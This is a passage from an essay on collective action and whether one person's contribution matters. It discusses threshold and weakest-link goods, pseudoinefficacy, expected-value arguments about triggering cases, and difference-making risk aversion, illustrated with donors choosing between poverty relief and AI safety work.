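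The other donors may be waiting to find out the same thing. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models a group that succeeds only if a minimum number of people take part. Nobody knows how much of a burden taking part would be for the others, so each person has a reason to wait and see who commits. The group always has some chance of success, but people can also stop joining before there are enough of them. A large group succeeds either immediately or never, depending on how quickly the required number rises as the group grows.

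Altruists face this problem too, because joining a doomed effort uses time and money that could have helped someone elsewhere. One remedy is a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if the project reaches its target.

### Weakest links and best shots

In the cases so far, contributions added up to a total, even when the benefit came in steps. Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that economists had usually assumed this, but that contributions can combine in other ways. Under a weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much of the good as its lowest contributor provides. Under a best-shot rule, it gets as much as its highest contributor provides.

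Suppose three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9 units. The total is 16, the weakest link is 2 and the best shot is 9. If the middle country raises its effort from 5 to 6, the total rises to 17, but the weakest link and the best shot don't change. Whether the extra unit helps therefore depends on how the efforts combine.

The economist Scott Barrett (2007) used similar categories for global public goods, which benefit people in every country. In a review of his book *Why Cooperate?*, Jonathan Anomaly (2009) gives slowing climate change as an example of a good that depends on total effort. Other countries can slow climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, since neither emits enough greenhouse gas to have much effect. Wiping out polio is a weakest-link good, because the disease has to disappear from every country.

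According to the Center for Global Development, smallpox remained in five countries in 1973, and health workers concentrated on finding and containing outbreaks there. They recorded the last endemic case in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. By 1973, better vaccination in a country already safe from smallpox would have done little to bring eradication closer. A person who wanted to help could usefully ask which country was furthest behind and whether they could help it.

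People outside the affected countries can often help pay to eradicate a disease. International donors provided $98 million of the roughly $298 million that the smallpox eradication campaign cost between 1967 and 1979, and the countries where smallpox was endemic provided the other $200 million. Vaccination also makes a child safer even if the campaign to eradicate the disease fails.

The best-shot rule applies to deflecting an asteroid. One country with a working system could protect everyone, and a second country's weaker system would add nothing. But nobody can be sure in advance which system will work. Suppose two teams each have an independent 60% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, so the second team adds 24 percentage points. An eleventh team with the same odds would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The value of starting a new team therefore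 depends on how likely it is to succeed where all the others fail. If that is very unlikely, it would be better to join the team with the best chance and try to improve it.

Hirshleifer concluded that self-interested people underprovide a public good much less severely under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up, and more severely under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, each person can ruin the result for everyone, so nobody can rely on the others to make up for their own laziness. He thought this explained why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. Under the best-shot rule, everyone hopes that somebody else will make the effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people take turns contributing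 in games under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the predictions.

The weakest-link rule may discourage altruists more than selfish people. A selfish participant has a reason to match the others, but an altruist who has already done more than the least active participant can't improve the result by doing even more. The best-shot rule is less of a problem for an altruist when nobody else has started, because one good attempt may be enough.

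### When several actors must all hold back

Some outcomes depend on what people refrain from doing. Barrett devotes a chapter to "mutual restraint", where states must agree on what not to do. Arms control is an example. If several countries can build a dangerous new weapon, one country's decision not to build it may achieve little unless the others hold back too.

Suppose ten countries could each build the weapon, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is about 60%. If a diplomat makes one country certain to hold back, that chance rises to about 63%. If each country had a 50% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten did would be about 0.1%, and making one country certain to hold back would raise it only to about 0.2%. So the value of restraining one actor depends heavily on how likely the others are to hold back.

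Real countries watch one another, so they don't decide independently. One country's restraint may reassure its rivals and so do more good than these figures suggest, or it may tempt them to get ahead. It matters who else would have to hold back, and what would persuade them to. Most private citizens are not among the actors whose restraint matters, so they can only try to influence someone who is. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* points out that problems of this kind in AI also vary in whether the outcome depends on one actor or several.

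Barrett (1999) compares many international problems to a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round with no authority to enforce an agreement, each country does better by breaking it. Treaties can change this. The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Once enough countries had signed, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. According to Barrett, this removed the incentive to free-ride and reassured each country that enough others would take part. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases applied only to the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could free-ride on their efforts.

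Anomaly thinks treaty design is only part of the explanation. Countries could agree more easily to limit CFCs because these had cheap and effective substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels was much more expensive at the time.

If every country were altruistic, the problem would be solved, since none would want to gain at the others' expense. But one altruistic country can't make the others hold back just by holding back itself. Mutual restraint is like the other six conditions in that one party's good intentions don't guarantee it. Good intentions don't stop a blood bank from having too much blood, or a clinic from running out of money before it opens.

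### The many-one effect

Even when none of these conditions holds, people often judge that one person's contribution isn't worth making. *Does One Person Make a Difference?*, a preprint, reports 13 experiments on this with 8,402 participants. People are more likely to think that the benefits to society outweigh the drawbacks for those who act when many people act than when one person or a few people do, which the researchers call the "many-one effect". For example, people might think that the cleaner air is worth the inconvenience if 10,000 people walk to work instead of driving, but not if one person does.

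This is inconsistent if each walk does the same good and takes the same extra time. Suppose each walk takes an extra 20 minutes. If the cleaner air from one walk isn't worth 20 minutes of someone's time, the cleaner air from 10,000 walks isn't worth 10,000 times 20 minutes, because multiplying both sides by 10,000 can't change which is bigger.

However, a participant might have a good reason for treating the two cases differently. Perhaps pollution harms people's health only above a threshold, and it takes thousands of walkers to get below it. In Experiments 2A to 2E, the researchers designed scenarios to limit such justifications, for instance by giving each additional person a smaller impact than the one before. The first walker then does the most good, so the average walker in a group of 10,000 does less good than someone walking alone. The effect persisted, although anyone who thinks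 the group's walks are worthwhile should be even more willing to approve of a single walk.

It also appeared among adults and children, people from individualistic and collectivistic populations, elected policymakers, and lawyers and judges. In some experiments, different people judged the single actor and the group, but in others the same people judged both, so the inconsistency can't have come only from comparing people with different values. The experiments included both imaginary cases and real decisions about how other participants should spend bonus payments.

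The researchers think that people compare an action's benefits, but not its costs, with the size of the problem. One person's walk seems to do nothing for a city's air, but 10,000 walks seem to help. The extra 20 minutes each walk takes doesn't look small in the same way, because people don't compare it with a large total. So as the number of walkers grows, the perceived benefits grow more than the perceived costs. The researchers call this "differential scope sensitivity", and Experiment 2F provides some support for it. If they are right, people are especially likely to dismiss one person's contribution when the problem is very large.

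*Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) describes nine experiments with similar groups of people, including one in which lawyers and judges interpreted a lawsuit over climate policy. It is probably an earlier account of the same research, so it shouldn't count as independent support. Lewis and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the impact of individuals, and that even very altruistic people may therefore make collective problems worse because they misjudge what their own actions do. This lesson complements Olson's.

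The experiments show that people judge inconsistently, but it is less clear which judgement is wrong. Someone who approves of 10,000 walks but not of one may be underrating the single walk. Or they may be forgetting that 10,000 people will each lose 20 minutes, more than 3,300 hours in total. To know which mistake it is, we would have to measure how much good a walk does. Participants were also judging what other people should do, and may think differently about their own choices.

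So Karl can use the many-one effect to question his friend's confidence that Karl's work on AI would do almost no good, if the friend is relying only on how small one person looks beside the problem. The effect doesn't show that the work would do much good.

### Pseudoinefficacy

Ruth's gift would make thirteen people better off, but it could feel pointless to her when she thinks about the other 811 million. The psychologists Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2014), in *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World*, call this "pseudoinefficacy", a false sense that helping is ineffective, caused by awareness of people one can't help.

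The idea came from two earlier studies. In one, people were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp if the camp held 250,000 people than if it held 11,000. In the other, people gave much less to a hungry seven-year-old girl in Africa when they learned she was one of millions who needed food. According to Arithmetic of Compassion, the researchers thought donors who saw the statistics felt their gift would make no appreciable difference to the overall problem.

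Bartels and Burnett (2011) describe a similar result about road safety. People thought better of a programme that would save two pedestrians a year when told that four people died at the intersection annually than when told that 1,700 died in car accidents across Pennsylvania. Psychologists call this "proportion dominance", because the proportion saved affects people's judgement more than the number. Behavioral Scientist's *How ‘Proportion Dominance’ Gets in the Way of Effective Giving* argues that donors should care about how much good they do, not how large the whole problem is.

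Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens when only a few people need help. They gave 94 students in Gothenburg 70 Swedish kronor each and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Students who read about one child gave 26.5 kronor on average. Students who read about two children, and learned that the money would go to one or the other, gave 20.2, about a quarter less. They also felt less positive about donating. They rated the gift as slightly less likely to make a real difference, but that gap could easily have been due to chance.

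Uncertainty about which child they would help can't fully explain the students' responses. The researchers showed another 104 students either one needy child or seven, only one of whom they could help. Some of those who saw seven knew which child it would be. On a scale from 0 to 7, these students expected a "warm glow" of 2.5 from donating, compared with 3.3 among students who saw one child alone. Their compassion for the child was also lower, at 3.2 instead of 4.1.

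In a third study, 543 Americans rated the warm glow they would expect from helping on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 for helping one child when no other child was in need, 50.8 when they had to leave one other child without help, and 47.1 when they had to leave six. The results were less clear when they could help two children. People who saw only one scenario gave a slightly higher rating when a third child went without help, but the difference was not statistically reliable. When the same people rated every scenario, leaving a third child without help lowered their rating from 53.7 to 51.4.

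These changes are fairly small, and the second and third studies measured how people expected to feel, not how much they gave. People also react differently. Västfjäll and colleagues found that some became more determined to help whoever they could when they thought about those they couldn't reach.

The studies do give Ruth a reason to distrust the feeling that her gift is pointless. If her money would help one child just as much whether or not six others are in need, the other six are no reason to give that child less. They might still be a reason to look for a charity that could help more of the children.

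### Adding up many people's contributions

People who dismiss a contribution because it looks small might take it more seriously if it is described together with many others like it. Adrian Camilleri and Richard Larrick tested this in experiments that Andrew Quist summarises in *Overcoming Pseudoinefficacy with the Collective Aggregation Effect*. They told one group of participants that a person who watched 20% less television for a week would save $0.14 and prevent 1.19 pounds of carbon dioxide emissions. They told another group that 1,000 people doing the same would save $140 and prevent 1,190 pounds. The second message was more persuasive, although it implied the same saving per person. Camilleri and Larrick got similar results with messages about unplugging phone chargers, taking shorter showers and donating to charity.

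They suggest three reasons. People notice a large number such as 1,190 pounds and pay less attention to the 1,000 people it takes to reach it. They also prefer benefits that come sooner, which may be why a message about 1,000 people acting for one day was more persuasive than one about a single person acting for 1,000 days. And people think an action is more likely to achieve its goal when they see the combined benefits of many people doing it.

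The first of these reasons is hardly a sign of better judgement, because someone who overlooks the 1,000 people may overestimate what watching less television achieves. Adding up contributions can correct for pseudoinefficacy, but it can also make a trivial action look important. Each person who switches off the television still saves only 14 cents and about half a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

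## Whether a tiny chance of making the difference is reason enough

Karl's friend is right that Karl will almost certainly not determine whether AI causes a catastrophe. But the friend can conclude that Karl's work does almost no good only by treating a very small chance as no chance at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called this a common mistake in moral arithmetic. He argued that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about, but a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore the same chance of killing a million people.

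How often people take the chance also matters. Suppose a country has 100 reactors with 1,000 critical components each, and every component has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a meltdown on any given day. Engineers who ignored each of these chances could expect a meltdown about every ten days. Some philosophers would still ignore chances below a certain limit, but we need a rough estimate of Karl's chance to know whether it falls below that limit.

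### A 1 in 25 chance of causing 25

Shelly Kagan applied similar reasoning to shopping in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens after every 25th sale. Most purchases have no effect on the orders, but a customer who doesn't know how many chickens have been sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next one. The purchase therefore adds 25 × 1/25 = 1 chicken to the butcher's orders in expectation. With crates of 1,000, the chance would be 1 in 1,000 and the expected increase would still be one chicken.

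Kagan calls this a triggering case, meaning that the outcome changes once a certain number of people have acted in the same way. Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross had already made the same argument for vegetarianism. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (2018), the philosopher Mark Budolfson quotes Norcross's version, in which 250 million Americans eat 25 chickens each a year and the industry responds only when 10,000 of them give up chicken. Each person who does so then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, or 25 in expectation, which is the number that person used to eat. Norcross admits that the 10,000 is a guess, but says the exact figure doesn't matter.

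It doesn't matter if most chicken purchases change nothing, because the effects of separate purchases have to add up to the effect of all of them. If 1,000 purchases cause farmers to raise 1,000 more chickens, the average is one chicken per purchase, even if 40 purchases each triggered an order of 25 and the other 960 had no effect. A customer who is equally likely to have made any of the 1,000 purchases therefore causes farmers to raise one more chicken in expectation.

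An election has only one threshold, close to an exact tie. A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin used poll-based forecasts to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. The average across the country was one in 60 million. In the states where a vote was most likely to matter, including New Mexico and Virginia, the chance was about one in 10 million.

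Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion in total. An average vote for that candidate is then worth $500 in expectation, and a vote in New Mexico is worth $3,000. But these values hold only if the voter knows which candidate is better. Someone who is only 60% sure has a 40% chance of helping the worse candidate, which reduces the expected value of an average vote to $100.

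### Budolfson's objection

Budolfson argues that customers usually know too much to assume they are equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. In his example, Richard sells paper T-shirts online. He prints 20,000 at the start of every month, and for many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. A neighbour buys the rest cheaply and burns them in his stove. If Richard sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next.

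The 18,001st sale would therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts. A purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that sale to cause one extra shirt to be made in expectation. But suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with about 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance that the other customers buy exactly 18,000 is then less than one in 10 billion, so the purchase causes less than a millionth of a shirt to be made in expectation.

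Similarly, Kagan's butcher might always have a few chickens left over, which he sells to a dog-food maker. One more customer would then reduce the leftovers without changing next week's order. If customers know this, each should put their chance of triggering an order far below 1 in 25, although an order would still bring 25 birds. So the expected effect of a purchase can be much smaller than the average effect of all purchases.

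Budolfson thinks slack of this kind exists at every stage between a farm and a shop. It doesn't have to be large, as long as it is reliably there. He makes the same point about electricity, where he thinks one household turning off its lights has too small an effect for a power station to detect.

Kagan's defenders might reply that the rarer a trigger is, the larger its effect must be. Budolfson denies that the effect has to be large enough to make up for the rarity. Even if one purchase of beef raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change the size of their herds. Many raise as many cattle as their budget allows or, if they lease government land, as many as their grazing permits allow. When conditions get worse, some feed their cattle less instead of keeping fewer.

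He compares markets to elections in which one candidate has a reliable lead. Suppose a million other people vote independently, and each has a 51% chance of choosing the favourite. The chance of an exact tie is about one in 10<sup>90</sup>, which is effectively zero. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of a tie would be about one in 1,250.

But the first figure depends on the 51% being exactly right. If the favourite's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 49% to 53%, the chance of a tie is about one in 40,000. The average lead is the same, so the enormous difference comes entirely from how sure we are of it. Budolfson accepts that voters may not know enough for the more extreme calculation to apply, but he thinks people who investigate large markets do.

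### Hedden's reply

The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, doubts that anyone knows this much about a real market. Richard's customers know his sales history and exactly when he will print more shirts. But Hedden says he doesn't know even roughly how many chickens people eat worldwide each year, or how far sales would have to fall before farmers raised fewer. He thinks the food industry is too complicated even for experts to locate these thresholds. A shopper might know that slack exists without knowing how close the next threshold is.

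He thinks slack spreads thresholds further apart rather than removing them, so crossing one should have a larger effect. He accepts that ranchers may keep the same number of cattle next year whatever happens to the price. In later years, though, lower profits could discourage newcomers and lead some ranchers to raise sheep for wool instead. Those who stay will have less money to spend on their herds. One purchase is very unlikely to cause any of this, but Kagan's argument relies on that small chance.

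A purchase can also be wrong even if its expected effect is smaller than the average effect. Suppose the suffering of one factory-farmed chicken outweighs the extra pleasure people get from eating 100 of them. Then buying one chicken would do more harm than good in expectation, even if it increased the expected number of chickens farmed by only a hundredth.

But a little ignorance isn't enough to restore Kagan's answer. Suppose Richard's customers think there is a 1% chance of a freak month, in which sales are equally likely to be any number between 10,000 and 30,000. The chance that a purchase is the 18,001st sale rises to about one in 2 million. In expectation, a purchase then causes thousands of times more shirts than before, but still only 0.0025.

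Hedden concedes that the expected effect depends on the evidence, so we can't show in advance that it equals the average. He also thinks it usually shrinks as people learn more, because most of them discover they aren't near a threshold. The few who discover they are exactly at one have a much larger effect than they thought. Sometimes we already know we are far from a threshold, which is why accountants don't all have to become farmers, even though it would be terrible if nobody grew food.

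Hedden concedes that polls often show voters roughly how far they are from a tie, so the likely consequences don't always give them a strong reason to vote. He also concedes that a producer like Richard, who prints far more shirts than he expects to sell, can deliberately keep demand away from the point where he would have to change his plans. Hedden thinks this is unlikely in farming, where many competing producers act separately and none controls total output.

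Budolfson's argument fits a safe state, or a blood bank whose manager keeps a reliable reserve. Hedden's fits a global market better, since nobody in it knows how close the next threshold is. But neither argument measures how much production falls when sales fall. A good measurement of that would be better evidence about chickens than either argument.

An act that triggers a harm may also change only when the harm happens. The philosopher Julia Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses a version of this objection, which she also attributes to Budolfson. Suppose one car journey pushes greenhouse gases past the level that causes a severe flood. With so many other people burning fuel, the world would have reached that level an instant later without it. Nefsky replies that emissions may one day peak and then fall. If the peak coincided with a threshold, one journey fewer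 could keep the world below it for good. She thinks this is very unlikely, but it gives each journey a tiny chance of making a difference.

Karl has a similar problem. If other people will keep working on AI safety until they succeed, his contribution may only make success come a little sooner. Whether that matters depends on how much time there is.

### A single goal of unknown difficulty

With a one-off catastrophe, Karl has no long series of orders to average over. There may be only one threshold, the unknown amount of work needed to prevent it. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating an area as a single problem of unknown difficulty when one discovery matters far more than all the others. The expected benefit should then often rise with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it, even though the actual benefit arrives all at once.

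Suppose that solving the problem costs somewhere between a and b, and that every doubling within this range is equally likely to include the true cost. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. It suits someone who doesn't even know how many zeros the figure has. If everyone else spends a total of R before a deadline, the chance that they spend enough is:

ln(R/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

A gift of g brings the total to R + g. It therefore adds this much to the chance of success:

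ln((R + g)/R) ÷ ln(b/a) ≈ g ÷ (R × ln(b/a))

The approximation is very close when g is much smaller than R.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that solving the problem costs between $100 million and $1 trillion, and that other people spend $1 billion. The range spans four powers of ten and $1 billion covers the first, so other people have a 25% chance of succeeding without any help. The highest cost is 10,000 times the lowest, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2. An extra $1,000 therefore adds 1,000 ÷ (1 billion × 9.2), or about one in nine million, to the chance of success. Karl's $5,000 would add about one in 1.8 million.

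The table shows what happens if we change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of success added by $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 9 million |
| Others spend $10 billion before the deadline | 1 in 92 million |
| The cost could be as high as $100 trillion | 1 in 14 million |
| There is a 50% chance that no amount of money is enough | 1 in 18 million |
| The cost is between $500 million and $2 billion | 1 in 1.4 million |
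| The cost is between $10 billion and $1 trillion | None |

Raising the upper limit a hundredfold reduces the effect by only a third. Narrowing the range can matter much more. If $1 billion is inside the narrower range, the gift is more likely to make the difference, because the threshold is probably nearby. If even the lowest possible cost is $10 billion, the donor knows, as Richard's customers do, that the threshold is out of reach, and another $1,000 can't bring success before the deadline.

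The chance also depends on the shape of the distribution. If every cost between $100 million and $1 trillion were equally likely, $1,000 would add only about one in a billion to the chance of solving the problem. But that distribution puts about half the probability above $500 billion, which is a strong claim about a problem nobody understands. A log-uniform distribution is more reasonable for someone who is unsure of the cost by several powers of ten, but it is still an assumption, and anyone who uses it should be able to explain why a cheap solution is as plausible as an expensive one.

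With a deadline, a small gift can decide whether the problem is ever solved. Suppose instead that there is no deadline, and other people will spend $100 million a year until they succeed. An extra $1,000 then brings success forward by about five minutes. If there is a 1% chance each year that the catastrophe will happen first, succeeding five minutes sooner lowers the risk by about one in 10 million. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the reduction is about one in 100 million.

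But a deadline can also be too close. Money that arrives a week before it may achieve nothing if hiring and training researchers takes a year. All these examples assume that the extra work helps rather than harms.

The friend can therefore accept every step of the calculation and still disagree with Karl about the inputs, but long odds alone don't show that the work is worth almost nothing.

### Helping without making a difference

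Nefsky thinks people can have a reason to contribute even if they have no chance of making the difference. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) takes its main example from Parfit. Ten thousand people in a desert are suffering from thirst, and 10,000 others each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will share the water equally among the people in the desert. Each pint gives each sufferer an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, which seems too little to change how anyone feels. But if all the contributors keep their pints, the people in the desert get no water.

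One reply is that adding a pint expresses solidarity. Nefsky answers that holding up a supportive banner would express it just as well, and the person could keep the water. She wants to explain why someone has a reason to add the water itself. In her view, a pint can make real progress towards relieving the suffering even if the result would be the same without it. Nefsky (2016, *Featured Philosop-her*) says people often think of voting this way. A Clinton supporter may see her vote as progress towards a Clinton victory without imagining that it will decide the election.

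James Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* sets out Julia Nefsky's conditions for an act to help bring about an outcome. The act must be able to form part of the outcome's cause. It must also not be superfluous, which means that when the person acts, it must be possible that the outcome will fail to happen at least partly because too few people act in that way.

In *The problem of collective impact*, Andrea Asker (2023) uses the example of passengers bailing out a leaking ship with buckets to show how an act can be part of a cause without helping. The ship has pumps that are certain to start in time if the passengers don't remove enough water. If the passengers succeed, each bucketful is part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it is superfluous because the pumps would otherwise have saved the ship. On Nefsky's view, the same bucketful would help if there were no pumps, even if the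 passengers later found that they had removed more water than necessary.

Hedden would question whether a single pint of water makes no difference. If each extra pint left the suffering exactly as bad as before, 10,000 pints would too. Since they don't, at least one pint must change how much someone suffers, even if that person can't notice the change. Nefsky isn't persuaded by arguments of this kind. She thinks an imperceptible change in something that causes suffering, such as a lack of water, doesn't have to change the suffering itself. If Hedden is right, we can go back to estimating the expected difference each pint makes.

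Fanciullo objects with a case in which a machine replaces the other donors and will release either 9,999 pints or none. If it releases them, nobody will notice one more pint, and if it doesn't, one pint will do nothing for 10,000 people. Adding a pint seems pointless, yet it appears to meet Nefsky's conditions. Her defenders could reply that a machine doesn't act, so if the relief fails, it won't be because too few people acted.

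But suppose the other 9,999 donors are machines, each as likely to release a pint as a human donor would be. That reply implies that a person has a reason to add a pint alongside human donors but not alongside machines, even though the water would do exactly the same thing in both cases. Fanciullo finds this hard to believe, especially if everyone else on earth will die without enough water. He concludes that if we do have a reason to contribute, Nefsky hasn't identified it.

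Asker doubts that these reasons would be strong enough to matter. Nefsky thinks their strength depends on how serious the outcome is, how large the person's causal contribution could be, and how uncertain the result is. A shopper who stops buying chicken may make only a small contribution to ending factory farming, and new laws or cheaper alternatives to meat might decide the outcome instead. Asker argues that a small chance of helping a little is no stronger a reason than a small expected difference. She does think Nefsky's account has one advantage, that it can apply even when there is no threshold.

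Nefsky also objects to using expected value to judge moral obligation. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun, with Ms Green, who rarely drives but occasionally takes an old car to the woods for a hike. Two of their trips could produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure. Judged by expected harm, either both trips are wrong or neither is, and Nefsky finds both results implausible. However, Ruth and Karl are asking how much good an action does, and the answer should be the same for two trips with the same effects.

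In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Frank Hindriks argues that a person is obliged to contribute only if there is a good enough prospect of helping to bring about the outcome and the person can raise its probability by an appropriate amount.

Valerie Soon (2021) points out in *An intrapersonal, intertemporal solution to an interpersonal dilemma* that campaigning for new laws doesn't avoid the problem, because one campaigner is also very unlikely to change the result. Soon looks instead at how people carry out long projects of their own. Someone training for a marathon can miss any one run without harm, but they would never be ready if they used this as an excuse every morning. A commitment gives them a reason to run today, and Soon argues that a commitment to a collective goal can work in the same way.

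This is useful advice for Karl if he has already decided to spend years on AI safety, since he shouldn't give up just because one day's work seems pointless. But it doesn't help him decide whether to make that commitment. Nefsky's account doesn't settle that choice either, because Ruth can help with her problem too. To compare the two problems, Karl still has to estimate how likely his work is to help and how much it could contribute.

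## Preferring help that is likely to succeed

Ruth could accept all of Karl's estimates, agree that his work has the higher expected value, and still choose to help with poverty because she wants to be fairly sure of doing some good. Unlike Karl's friend, who treats a small chance of success as no chance at all, Ruth knows the chance is real but would rather not bet on it.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) discusses a donor called Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. Evie is convinced that preventing human extinction has the highest expected value. But she thinks her money would almost certainly do almost no good there, because the chance that it prevents extinction might be one in a trillion trillion. A health charity would give her a much better chance of doing a modest amount of good.

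The tiny number is the chance that Evie changes the outcome, not the chance of extinction. Even if the probability of extinction were 10%, her $1,000 would almost certainly make no difference. So telling Evie that the danger is serious doesn't answer her.

One in a trillion trillion is an illustration, and a very pessimistic one. Suppose humanity could survive for another billion years with 10 billion people alive at any time. At Evie's odds, the chance of saving that whole future is worth about five minutes of one person's life, so the health charity would also have the higher expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives a similar example in which a donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million billion, which adds about 9,000 years of life in expectation. The same money spent on mosquito nets has a 90% chance of saving ten young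 children, who would each live another 70 years, and a 10% chance of achieving nothing, so it adds 630 years in expectation. A donor who picks the nets gives up about 93% of the expected benefit to be fairly sure of saving someone.

### Two kinds of caution

A risk-averse person prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average result, such as $100 for certain over an even chance of $50 or $150. People who make the choice that tempts Evie often say they are risk-averse, but this explains the choice only if they are risk-averse about their own effect. Greaves and colleagues call this difference-making risk aversion, where the difference is how much better things go than if the person had done nothing.

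People can also be cautious about how well the world goes, whoever is responsible, and this can lead to the opposite choice. Buying fire insurance is cautious even though the homeowner will probably get nothing for her money, because it pays out when she would otherwise be ruined. Similarly, if extinction is the worst thing that could happen, someone who is cautious about the world has an extra reason to help prevent it, even though the help will probably make no difference.

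Difference-making risk aversion can also explain why donors split their money. Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who is choosing between a malaria charity and a deworming charity. He thinks that each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run and that the malaria charity is slightly better on average. Giving everything to the malaria charity therefore has the highest expected value, but splitting the money reduces the chance that he achieves nothing to perhaps 25%.

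### The coin toss

Greaves and colleagues argue that being cautious about the difference one makes conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean wanting the world to be better. They don't object to talk of making a difference in itself, because someone who maximises the expected difference they make will choose the same actions as someone who maximises the expected good.

In their first argument, a coin toss decides how many people survive a disaster. A donor can do nothing, choose A or choose B.

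| | Survivors if heads | Survivors if tails | Lives the donor saves if heads | Lives the donor saves if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

If x is 1, A gives an even chance of 10 or 20 survivors, and B gives an even chance of 10 or 21. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. B stochastically dominates A, because both are certain to leave at least 10 survivors and both have a 50% chance of leaving at least 20, but only B can leave 21. Anyone who simply wants more people to survive should choose B.

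A donor who is cautious about her own effect sees option A as saving 10 people for certain and option B as a gamble between saving nobody and saving 21. If she is cautious enough, she will choose A.

How much good she would give up depends on how cautious she is. Suppose she values saving lives by the square root of the number saved, so that saving four times as many people is only twice as good to her. A is then worth √10 and B is worth ½√(20 + x), so she prefers A whenever x is below 20. (Greaves and colleagues give the limit as 2.5 in the working paper, but this doesn't fit their payoffs.) If x were 19, she would choose to save 10 people for certain over an even chance of saving 39.

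The case is unusual because B helps only when things would otherwise have gone badly. Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thinks cautious donors can avoid dominated options if they watch for cases like this. She doubts that giving to malaria charities instead of preventing extinction is a dominated option.

But *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) shows that if we are uncertain enough about the value of everything our choice doesn't affect, options with a higher expected value often stochastically dominate safer ones. Suppose the world's total value is so uncertain that saving one more life raises the chance of reaching any given total by one in a billion. A one-in-ten chance of saving 20 lives then raises that chance by about two in a billion, so it dominates saving one life for certain. This reasoning can fail when the possible gain is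 very large compared with the uncertainty. It may therefore count against Ruth's caution about ordinary risks without requiring Evie to accept odds of one in a trillion trillion.

### Rio and Renzo

The second argument concerns two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose Safe or Risky. Safe saves two lives for certain but does harm as bad as losing x lives. Risky saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. The risks are linked so that if both choose Risky, exactly one succeeds. The table gives the total lives saved, minus the harm.

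| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
| Renzo chooses Risky | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

If both use the square-root rule, each values Safe at √(2 − x) and Risky at half of √4, which is 1. Each therefore prefers Safe when x is less than 1, whatever the other does. If x is 0.5, they both choose Safe and save the equivalent of three lives between them, although they would have been certain to save four if both had chosen Risky.

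Purely benevolent people can also miss the best result. Two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrongly where the other would go. Rio and Renzo, however, have no false beliefs. If they maximised the expected number of lives saved, both choosing Risky would be stable, because neither could improve the expected total by switching to Safe. In any group of people who share the same beliefs and maximise the same expected value, nobody can do better by departing from the best joint plan if everyone else is following it.

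Greaves and colleagues admit that the argument isn't conclusive. If two people care only about how the world goes, but one is more cautious about it than the other, they can still end up with a worse result than they could have had. Greaves and colleagues suggest that the difference in caution is to blame in that case, whereas it can't explain why Rio and Renzo go wrong, because they are equally cautious.

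Evie's choice is also less clear-cut than Rio's, because even if many donors gave to prevent extinction, they might still fail. In the earlier invented example, an extra $1,000 had about a one-in-nine-million chance of making the difference. But a million such gifts would double the $1 billion that other people spend and raise the chance of success from 25% to about 32.5%. If a million donors each refuse because their own chance is so small, together they give up those 7.5 percentage points. That is far from a negligible chance to lose, though Rio and Renzo give up a certain gain.

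### When nobody knows the odds

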